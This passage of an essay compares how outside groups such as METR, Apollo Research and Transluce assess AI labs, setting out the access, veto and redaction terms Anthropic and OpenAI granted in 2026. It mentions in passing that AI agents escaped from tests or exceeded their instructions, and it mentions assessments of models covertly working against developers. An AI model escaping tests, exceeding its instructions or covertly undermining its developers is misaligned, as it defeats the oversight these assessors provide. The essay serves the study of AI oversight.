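Shared personnel are stronger evidence. Amodei now runs Anthropic. METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Steinhardt's Transluce is now assessing OpenAI. People who wrote the early papers thus helped build both AI labs and the organisations that assess them, and they surely brought some of their ways of working with them.

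Even so, career overlap does not show that anyone learned this practice from these papers. Steinhardt, for example, had trained at a university where joint work with companies was routine. None of the twelve authors founded Apollo Research, the outside group in the clearest recent case of co-authorship. People who do the work ordinarily sign the paper, so the byline in 2025 would have been the same if the three papers had never existed.

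On this evidence, the early papers extended an existing norm of co-authorship to safety research, which had seldom benefited from it, rather than creating a new norm. That may have mattered a good deal, since a lab's name gave safety research standing it had lacked.

### From co-authors to assessors

Outsiders now also assess systems that labs have built, a form of collaboration not anticipated in the early papers. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to evaluate since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It describes the work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods and reach their own conclusions.

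METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations that METR published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their weights private. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could study without the developers' help because the weights were free to download. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of the models.

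The terms have changed quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public information. Later that year, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let the company veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing. They made minor changes after hearing its comments but kept all their conclusions.

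In the summer of 2026, news that AI agents had escaped from tests or exceeded their instructions increased the pressure for outside checks. In September, Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of what it knows could help criminals or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

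Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) describes the publication terms. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

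Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners do not write papers with the banks, which is another reason to doubt that the early papers were the model.

The first big test came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

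METR also writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds much wider than a few narrow categories. Perhaps the two documents describe different agreements, or perhaps the categories are broad in practice. Either way, a right to redact can matter more than a right to veto. Anthropic had the power to suppress the earlier review but changed nothing in it, whereas it could not suppress the later one but removed much of its supporting material. But the reviews also had different subjects. The earlier one was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and may have contained little that a competitor would want.

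### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, a month after Anthropic, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own task and terms, some of which the assessors published themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is especially detailed, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms of several others.

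| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training | Lessons from the work, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
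| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |

The restriction on Transluce is serious. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about it. Their full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the internal model turned out to be the most worrying one, the public would not know.

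Under an unusual condition in Apollo's agreement, its team cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning may reach readers only as a note that the company declined to confirm something.

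OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles the company published in September had already included time to fix problems. The 2018 report on misuse had pointed to the same custom among security researchers. A delay makes sense when a finding would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a company has been careless, because it then mainly gives the company time to prepare a reply.

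Several safety researchers thought that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired that autumn, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating one of the escapes. He said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to withdraw the promise quietly.

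OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz was pleased that the company had voluntarily invited credible assessors, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise.

Embedded assessment is not yet a norm. The complaints are mostly evidence that people expected a chief executive to do what he had said two months earlier. OpenAI answered that there were no standards, which it could hardly have done if labs and assessors already agreed on what an assessor should see.

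Disclosing the conditions of the work may become a norm sooner than co-authorship, though the three early papers contain no such disclosures. METR opens its assessments with a statement about redactions. Apollo considers the right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to its agreement. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If an assessor now published a report on a lab without any such statement, other assessors would probably ask why.

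### What each offers a reader who wants an unbiased finding

Outside groups still co-author papers with labs as well as assessing them. Apollo Research, for example, has written papers with OpenAI and is now assessing it. Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders do each, but the two mostly serve different purposes. When a lab and an outside group want to develop a method, as Apollo and OpenAI did in 2025, they still tend to write a paper together. When the question is whether a lab's own systems or claims are sound, a joint byline is awkward because the lab would be helping to assess itself.

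A co-authored paper usually offers more evidence than an outside assessment. Readers of the anti-scheming study can see how the team measured covert actions and tested whether the models had noticed the tests, but they can't see what the authors disagreed about or what OpenAI's half of the team might have preferred to leave out. An assessment offers more independence. METR, not Anthropic, decided what to conclude about the speed of Anthropic's research, but readers cannot check most of what persuaded it.

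Hidden evidence matters less when the question has a clear answer. An accountant can certify a company's bank balance without publishing the statements, since any competent accountant would reach the same figure. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. Another assessor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and the public would have no way to tell which was right.

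Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early for the field to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to check it, but companies do not yet make standard claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra also thinks that standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement.

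The assessors' independence also has limits. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce's staff, but it has to approve them and decides whether they get more access. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair because its main audience is OpenAI's staff. An outsider who helps a lab's researchers find faults in a model may be very useful to them but not much of a check on the lab.

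When a model's weights are public, readers can get evidence from evaluators independent of the developer. METR evaluated DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests. But outsiders can examine only the finished model, not how the company trained it or what it does with unreleased models.
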